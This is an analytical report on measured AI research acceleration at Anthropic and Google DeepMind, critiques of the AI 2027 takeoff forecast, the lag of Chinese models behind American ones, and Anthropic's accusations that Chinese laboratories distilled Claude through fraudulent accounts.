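The most damaging criticism is that the scenario assumes implausibly large speed-ups. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the forecast's own median estimates imply human researchers with no additional compute would need well over a century to get from an AI that can do all the coding to superintelligence. The last two stages alone would take them 19 and 95 years. In the scenario, the whole process takes about nine months because AI speeds up research by a growing multiple, which eventually reaches 2,000. If bottlenecks held that multiple at 25, the last two stages would take about four and a half years, giving China much more time to obtain chips.

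Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* illustrates what a multiplier of 2,500 would require. AI might choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, eliminate bugs that waste half of the experiments, and use one twenty-fifth of the compute per experiment. Each of these would be a remarkable achievement, and the scenario requires close to all of them.

The forecasters had allowed for bottlenecks in the early stages. In their forecast, AI that makes coding about 100 times as fast speeds up algorithmic progress only fivefold. The "superhuman AI researcher" milestone was meant to cover everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to improve AI's research abilities. In a discussion under the Amdahl post, the critic was surprised by how broad this was, and one of the forecasters agreed that the description should have been clearer. The broad definition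 removes the human bottleneck, but it also makes the milestone harder to reach. The forecasters have since acknowledged that the takeoff forecast relies heavily on intuition. Their revised model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), assumes smaller early speed-ups and puts full coding automation three to five years later.

Another dispute was about Chinese chips. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* criticized the compute forecast for nearly ignoring Chinese production just as Huawei was introducing a system that might rival Nvidia's. Dean had included Chinese chips, which he expected to be about three years behind Nvidia's in quality, but had said little about them. *Why America Wins* added that Huawei's system needed about twice as much chip and memory area for the same performance and still relied on Taiwanese and South Korean parts. The authors agreed, though,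 that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion did not come until the 2030s.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) disagreed with the scenario about how closely model performance follows compute. It predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year despite the chip shortage, and that the American compute advantage would matter more for transforming the economy. In October 2026, released Chinese models were about six months behind American ones, which is closer to the scenario's forecast than to RAND's. This does not show that the difference in compute caused the lag, and the comparison leaves out models that companies have not released.

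*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, drops the assumption that one American company is clearly ahead and gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that OpenAI and Anthropic were both adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, so chips may be concentrating in several companies at once. Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 gave OpenAI 20% of the world's AI compute, Google's AI development 16%, Elon Musk's company xAI 12% and Anthropic 11%. A centralised Chinese project would have 12%, as much as xAI and slightly more than Anthropic.

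## Measured research acceleration at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

By late 2026, the research multipliers forecast in *AI 2027* could be compared with measurements. Staff from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. This is direct evidence for the first premise, that AI systems speed up AI research, but readers cannot fully check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

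### The estimate of 1.9

METR's public case relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
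|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Same data, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

If the acceleration factor is 1.9, Anthropic made almost two years of progress at the earlier rate in the year to October 2026, whereas a factor of 1.1 would mean that progress hardly accelerated.

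METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Catching up could have a similar effect, since a company that overtakes its rivals improves faster than the industry as a whole. In a contest between countries, the pace of the whole frontier may matter more than that of one company.

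The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Benjamin Todd had earlier noted, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that unusually large training compute might explain that jump. The newer internal models make a single jump less plausible, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

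AECI covers well-specified tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how closely progress on these tasks tracks broader ability. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The best models already answer most questions correctly, so the scores no longer distinguish them well.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A new training method can also nearly double the pace of progress, without a feedback loop from AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. At roughly that time, companies started to build reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to rely more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The acceleration Epoch AI found was about as large as the one METR measured, and it came well before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code. METR's baseline starts in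 March 2024, so Anthropic's speed-up comes on top of this earlier one.

More compute or staff could also speed up progress. Both were already growing during the baseline period, so they could explain an acceleration only if they had started to grow faster. METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. Extra compute for experiments or better data could still have played a role, and METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. At 80%, AI would contribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years of progress per year, and everything else would contribute 0.2.

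The evidence for this attribution is mostly secret. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration were redacted. Anthropic also removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, Anthropic believes that even a description of how its research is going could help rivals. That suggests research knowledge could still spill over to rivals, and that the leader is trying to reduce this.

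METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of its compute split between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, but anyone who accepts it is relying heavily on METR's judgement.

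The loop that METR describes still includes people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Ben Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

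### Why eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress

AI's effect on the amount of code written is much larger than its effect on research progress. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this increase that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output under every standard economic model he tried, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. AI may write longer code for the same job, in which case part of the eightfold increase is just extra length.

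If coding and the rest of a researcher's work count equally, and total output is the square root of their product, then eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

Cotra's simple model covers the remaining steps. If labour and compute for experiments also count equally, 2.8 times as much labour makes software progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Software is in turn only one source of progress. If it normally provides between half and two-thirds of the total, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5:

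| Quantity | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 8 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times |
| Software progress | 1.7 times |
| Overall AI progress | 1.3–1.5 times |

The calculation leaves out what AI contributes to research besides code, such as analysing results or suggesting experiments.

Cotra works in the opposite direction, from the doubling of overall progress to how much AI must be helping researchers. Software progress would have to be two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, AI must be making researchers roughly ten times as productive, though the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

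If this is right, it supports the second premise as well as the first. Anthropic could have sustained a pace of 1.9 only if its AI systems were helping more and more, rather than providing a one-off gain. But the argument depends on AI being the main cause and on ideas getting harder to find about as quickly as Cotra assumes.

Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which fits Cotra's estimate well. Such reports are weak evidence. In a May survey about AI tools (METR, 2026), people typically said the tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two figures can differ because AI makes some tasks quick enough to be worth doing for the first time, and those tasks are usually not very valuable.

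OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, separates the evidence into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs are the use of AI agents and their cost relative to human labour. The evidence about process is research activity and researchers' opinions. The outputs are code, experiments and an OpenAI version of the capabilities index. Of the outputs, only the index measures whether the models are getting better.

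The multiplier in *AI 2027* covers only algorithmic progress, so it can't be compared directly with figures for overall progress. If half of ordinary progress comes from compute, doubling the pace of overall progress corresponds to a multiplier of 3, which the scenario's leading company reaches in January 2027. Mowshowitz accordingly puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. METR's low figure of 1.3 for overall progress would correspond to a multiplier of only 1.6, close to the scenario's value for early 2026.

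### Anthropic's account of its own acceleration

In May, METR (2026) had already criticised how Anthropic assessed automated research in its February report on risks from its models. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

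The public version of Anthropic's next risk report, released in August, described a significant speed-up from AI of less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

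Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, sets a threshold at 2, though the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly automation rather than extra compute or other inputs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold.

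In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows either basis, so the statement does not confirm METR's estimate. Cotra thinks METR's findings show the threshold had already been crossed.

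### No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research. According to the report, some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

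The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. Someone who saw only the scores could have taken the result for the start of a feedback loop. The same problem affects any outside estimate of acceleration, because companies rarely publish how much compute or labour went into a model.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 29, 2026) reports a different emphasis from the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who describes recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. This is compatible with the October report, since AI can help with every stage while people still limit the overall speed. Google's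 situation may also have changed between the two statements. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure comparable to the index, and a faster release schedule is poor evidence of faster progress, because a company can release smaller improvements more often.

Google and Anthropic both have frontier models and very large amounts of compute, so their different results do not fit easily with a simple version of the compounding argument. Anthropic's AI may be better at research, or the company may use it more effectively. The two may also be closer than they appear, because each measured progress with its own index. Epoch AI warned in its study of the 2024 acceleration that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check, which is another reason for caution about such indices. If Anthropic really has accelerated and Google has not, having a frontier model does not guarantee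 faster research, and differences between companies in the same country could be as large as those between countries.

### A leader at 1.9 and a follower at 1.0

If a leader improves at 1.9 times the old pace while a follower continues at the old pace, the gap between them grows each year by 0.9 years of old-pace progress. A leader that starts six months ahead is 1.4 years ahead after one year and 2.3 years ahead after two.

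If the follower accelerates too, the result depends on how much and how soon. It might reach 1.4 immediately, for instance by using AI tools that are already on sale. Or it might reach the full 1.9 six months after the leader, when its own models become as good as the leader's were at the start. After two years, the three cases look like this:

| Follower's pace | Capability gap, in old-pace progress | Calendar lag | Catch-up time if the leader stops |
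|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 throughout | 2.3 years | 14.5 months | 28 months |
| 1.4 throughout | 1.5 years | 9.5 months | 13 months |
| 1.0 for six months, then 1.9 | 11 months | 6 months | 6 months |

In the last case, the gap nearly doubles during the first six months and then stays constant. The lead would compound only if the leader kept accelerating or the follower failed to copy the acceleration.

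Even the first case falls far short of the 30-year advantage that Kokotajlo considered decisive. At constant speeds of 1.9 and 1.0, the gap would take about 33 years to become that large. It would take about 15 years with METR's high figure of 3, and about a century with its low figure of 1.3. The measured speed-up therefore matters mainly because it may be an early stage of a much larger acceleration.

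The follower's pace of 1.0 is an assumption. METR studied Anthropic, not any Chinese company, and Chinese laboratories are automating parts of their own research. The calendar lag is a rough check on this assumption. If a follower began six months behind and stayed at 1.0, it would be almost nine months behind after a year, and its lag would then grow by nearly six months a year. If the lag stays at six months, either the follower has accelerated too or the leader is keeping its fastest progress out of its released models.

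## Chinese laboratories as fast followers, from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

If automated research were already carrying American laboratories away from their Chinese rivals, Chinese models would take longer and longer to reach each American milestone. The release dates do not show this so far. Since 2024, Chinese laboratories have come close to major American advances within about one to seven months:

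| American advance | American models | Comparable Chinese or open models | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Agents that complete 12-hour tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Open-weight models, about June 2026 on trend | 4.4 months |
| Long office projects | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 (slightly lower score) | about 5 weeks |
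| Breaking into software | Best closed models of March–April 2026 | Best open-weight model of October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key releases since January 2025 of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nine of the ten were Chinese, so the lag of open models is a fair stand-in for China's.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the first delay as the time between the release of an open model's weights and the earlier release of the first public proprietary model with an equal or higher score. For agents, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measure of the longest task, in hours of human work, that AI completes half the time. Closed models handled tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models did, a gap equal to 4.4 months of progress at the closed models' pace. The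 research company SemiAnalysis found that two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, were usable as coding agents, unlike R1.

The closest match was on office projects that involve thousands of files. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis rated Kimi K3 at 1543 and Claude Fable 5 at 1574 (*Kimi K3*, 2026). If these work like chess ratings, Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons. But K3 averaged nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

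Followers have been slower in hacking, the ability for which Anthropic's Claude Mythos is best known. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the delay at six to seven months. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users, so the test does not show that it can find unknown flaws by itself, as Mythos has.

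### How DeepSeek reproduced o1

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it kept the details of its training method secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. But it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model improved with more training and more time to think about each question, so every other laboratory knew which approach to investigate.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general model finished in December 2024. It gave V3 maths and coding problems whose answers a program could check, had it write several attempts at each one, and adjusted it towards the attempts that did better than the rest. The model developed long chains of reasoning, in which it checked and corrected its own work, without people writing examples of them. Because DeepSeek compared the attempts with one another, it did not need to train a second model to judge them. DeepSeek then published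 both the weights and the training method, which gave the next follower far more information than DeepSeek had started with.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) repeats the common claim that R1 cost $6 million to train while American competitors spent about $100 million, but adds that overall development probably cost much more. According to DeepSeek's own papers, the final training of V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000. The total of $5.9 million leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and failed runs, which are the costs that matter for judging how cheaply a laboratory can follow the leaders.

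The saving is smaller when measured in computing operations. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and that OpenAI's GPT-4, released 22 months earlier, took about five times as many. By Abiri's figures, the cost of reaching GPT-3's level fell tenfold in two years, so a fivefold saving over 22 months is not unusual, although R1 was also a much better model than GPT-4. Some of what looked like a Chinese breakthrough in cost was progress that any good laboratory could have made by then.

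### Lawful ways to catch up

Once followers know that a method works, they can find many of the details in published research. Abiri notes that developers released 65.7% of new foundation models openly in 2023, up from 44.4% the year before. Most leading open models are now Chinese, so Chinese laboratories can also learn from one another, and they could still do so if American companies published nothing.

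Knowledge also spreads through people. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had studied in China as undergraduates. Many people who could take American methods to China therefore have ties there, though the figure does not show how many returned. Abiri points out that trade secret law and confidentiality agreements can protect specific information, but not the general skill and judgement that researchers take to a new job.

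Followers also save compute through engineering. DeepSeek's models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network runs for each word. Moonshot saved work in another way with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes as K3 with further training. Moonshot could therefore launch a much stronger model three months after K3 without building a new one from scratch. (American companies say that distillation of their models explains part of this progress, which is disputed.)

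However, following closely is no longer especially cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per test task, almost as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Moonshot's previous models. The cheap Chinese models are further behind, and the one that came closest to the frontier needed a lot of compute, which matters more for a country short of chips.

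### Two months or eight

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones differ, even for the same model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results suggested the model matched American models that were about two months old, but CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind.

CAISI used a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Fitting this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks gives an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

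The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved about 96% of the problems from a university mathematics competition, because the problems are now too easy for both. On CAISI's private test of moving software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing how the models did.

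*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. A company trying to show that it has caught up has more reason to do this tuning, although American companies do it too.

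The measured lag also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison, because models come out every few months and a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that measuring from the weaker of the two overstates the lag and measuring from the stronger understates it, and recommends fitting smooth trends instead. For example, R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, between o1-mini's 137 in September 2024 and the full o1's 143 in December. Its lag is 130 days counting from o1-mini and 34 days counting from o1.

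Stanford's AI Index measures the gap by ratings rather than dates, using Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers. The American lead there fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, and the 2026 edition put it at 2.7%. These small percentages can mislead because the ratings have an arbitrary zero point. On a rating of about 1,500, a lead of 2.7% means people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Many questions on the site are easy for both models, so the result is weak evidence of how they compare on hard research tasks.

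| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Stanford | Ratings by users, 2026 | 2.7 points |

### Whether the gap widened in late 2026

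Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on October 23 after a quiet period for Chinese laboratories. She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two months of silence from Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?") that Artificial Analysis ranked the model fourth in the world, and that it would cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to three.

Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index. K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to twelfth, with a score of 46, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. By early December the new Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 and K3.1 Pro 47. The gap had therefore grown from three points to 18 in about six weeks, but the first nine of those 15 extra points appeared when the tests changed, and only the last six came after it, mostly from a stronger American model. (A point on the new index is not worth exactly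 the same as a point on the old one.)

Three of the nine tests account for at least 9.5 of the 12 points by which K3.1 Pro trailed in October. They cover carrying out scientific research tasks on a computer, writing code that a project's maintainers would accept, and answering very hard academic questions. Two of these tests were new to the index and the third was revised. K3.1 Pro led all models on another coding test with 67%, but on the new coding test, whose tasks are private, it scored at most 28%, compared with 46% for Opus 5.5. Much of the gap probably existed before October but did not show up on the old tests. The gap is largest in skills close to those that AI needs to do AI research.

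The new results also show how much China's position depends on one company. The best open-weight models at the time scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap American model.

Raschka avoids the problem of changing tests by using a separate Artificial Analysis index with one continuous scale. On this index, the lag when a model's weights came out has shrunk from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. By December 3, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open model. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases something better, so quiet periods like the one in September look like a collapse.

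The 64-day lag may be an underestimate because of rounding. K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5, from June, and roughly equalled Claude Fable 5.1, from September. Its true position could be anywhere between them, which gives a lag of 64 to 148 days. On Epoch AI's index the same model was six months behind at launch, so the two indices disagree even at the top of that range.

Epoch AI's scores make it possible to compare the lag with the capability gap. The American model that first passed K3.1 Pro's score, on April 23, was probably GPT-5.5, which scored about 158:

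| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best American score | 154 | 174 |
| Leading Chinese score | 145 | about 158 |
| Capability gap | 9 points | about 16 points |
| Calendar lag | 8 months | 6.5 months |

On these rough figures, the gap nearly doubled while the lag became slightly shorter. The gap grew because American progress sped up after April, which the lag does not reflect yet. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that pace, Chinese laboratories would need almost 14 months to gain 16 points, and the lag would roughly double. To keep the lag at six or seven months, they would have to reach 174 by about May 2027, which would mean improving at more than twice that pace. If they did, it would be good evidence that they had accelerated too, whether with AI's help or by copying the results of American acceleration.

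### Does a human-paced record predict an automated future?

Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the record of fast followers to argue against what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. That idea makes sense only if moving faster produces a lasting lead. Abiri argues that it doesn't, because the gap between American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena almost closed in 13 months despite large American advantages. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and, in 2024, $109 billion of private AI investment to China's $9.3 billion. Cheaper computation, open research and the movement of researchers spread each advance within months.

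This is strong evidence that a single advance gives only a brief advantage, but weaker evidence that a country's lead is brief. In Epoch AI's data, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The United States kept losing its advantage in one technique and gaining another in the next, so its overall lead lasted. Abiri's figures also end in February 2025, just after R1, when *How far behind are open models?* found the gap at its smallest.

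Followers have already coped with one acceleration. The frontier rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, compared with six for models without reasoning, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model 130 days after the first. But that acceleration came from a training method, which a competent team could reproduce once it knew roughly what to try. If the next one comes from large numbers of AI systems doing research, a follower will need a model good enough to do the research and enough chips to run it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could gain another advantage that is hard to copy by training their models directly on feedback from their many users.

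Automation could also help followers, perhaps more than leaders. Reproducing a known result is a well-specified task with a clear test of success, which is the kind of work AI already does best. A follower's AI might rebuild a method in days once the follower knew that the method worked. Ideas would still spread through papers and job changes at human speed, though, and leaders would have more reason to keep their methods secret. No one has yet measured how much AI shortens the time needed to copy an advance.

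Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. The value of a lead of a few months therefore depends on how much progress is made in that time. At 14 points a year, a follower four months behind trails by about five points. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be 47 points, about the difference between the original GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

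## The distillation dispute and the narrowing of spillover

Chinese laboratories built part of their record as fast followers while they had access to American models, often through resellers. American companies are now trying to end that access. If copying from those models explains much of that record, Chinese laboratories may fall further behind even if American research gets no faster.

### How a stronger model trains a weaker one

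To distil a strong "teacher" model, a developer sends it many tasks, saves its responses and trains a weaker "student" on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The developer needs only the teacher's responses, not its weights or code.

A model learns more from a full record of how a task was done than from the final answer alone. When an AI agent fixes a bug in a large program, the result may be only a few lines of code. The full record also shows how the agent explored the program, found the bug, chose a fix, ran tests and changed its approach when they failed. Qi thinks such records are now the most valuable kind of training data, and that they let a company with limited compute build a fairly good model.

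Distillation saves compute because a stronger teacher model needs fewer attempts to produce successes the student can learn from, and those attempts run on someone else's chips. Suppose a student succeeds at a difficult task once in 100 attempts. By trial and error, it needs about 100 attempts, each perhaps hours long, for every success it can learn from. A teacher that succeeds half the time needs about two. If training on the teacher's records raises the student's success rate to one in five, the student's own practice then yields 20 times as many successes from the same number of attempts.

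A teacher model can also grade the student model's work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude score responses against set criteria for use in reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts, so it could in principle surpass its teacher at tasks where judging an answer is easier than producing one.

### The accusations and the replies

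In that disclosure, published on February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These had generated more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's response. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used resellers that ran large networks of accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories:

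| Laboratory | February disclosure | September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million exchanges, May–July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total, though some of the increase may reflect better detection. In June, Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba was responsible for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September count for Alibaba, which covers May to July, is five times as high.

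Some laboratories allegedly obtained Claude's responses indirectly. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and keeping the responses for training. It says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records.

All these counts and attributions come from Anthropic. It says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and, in Moonshot's case, details that matched the public profiles of senior staff, but outsiders cannot check this. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and wants the US government to act against them.

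Others have made similar accusations. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and was disguising its methods, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On September 8, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's list of the six includes StepFun, which Anthropic had not named, so the agencies probably had some evidence from other sources.

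China's government rejects the accusations. Its embassy called similar White House claims in April "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who had not read the American reports, credited Chinese progress to self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies.

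The accused companies have said less. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called Anthropic's accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

Part of the dispute is about permission. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objects to rivals using fraudulent accounts to distil its models without authorisation. The Commerce Ministry says the accusations have no legal basis. American law may indeed be unclear, since Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) suggests that Congress clarify that such distillation is illegal.

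### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

The American agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, as CyberScoop quotes them. Anthropic says more cautiously that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It reports that distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments, from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories had collected, but gives no figures. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves Chinese laboratories from building their own data pipelines. Qi thinks nobody can yet say accurately how much distillation contributed to each company's models, and credits DeepSeek with many original innovations.

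The number of exchanges poorly predicts the quality of the resulting model. Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot between May and July, yet Moonshot had the highest-ranked Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index in early December. Moonshot may have made better use of what it collected, or collected more than Anthropic detected. But if distillation were the main source of model quality, Alibaba would probably be ahead.

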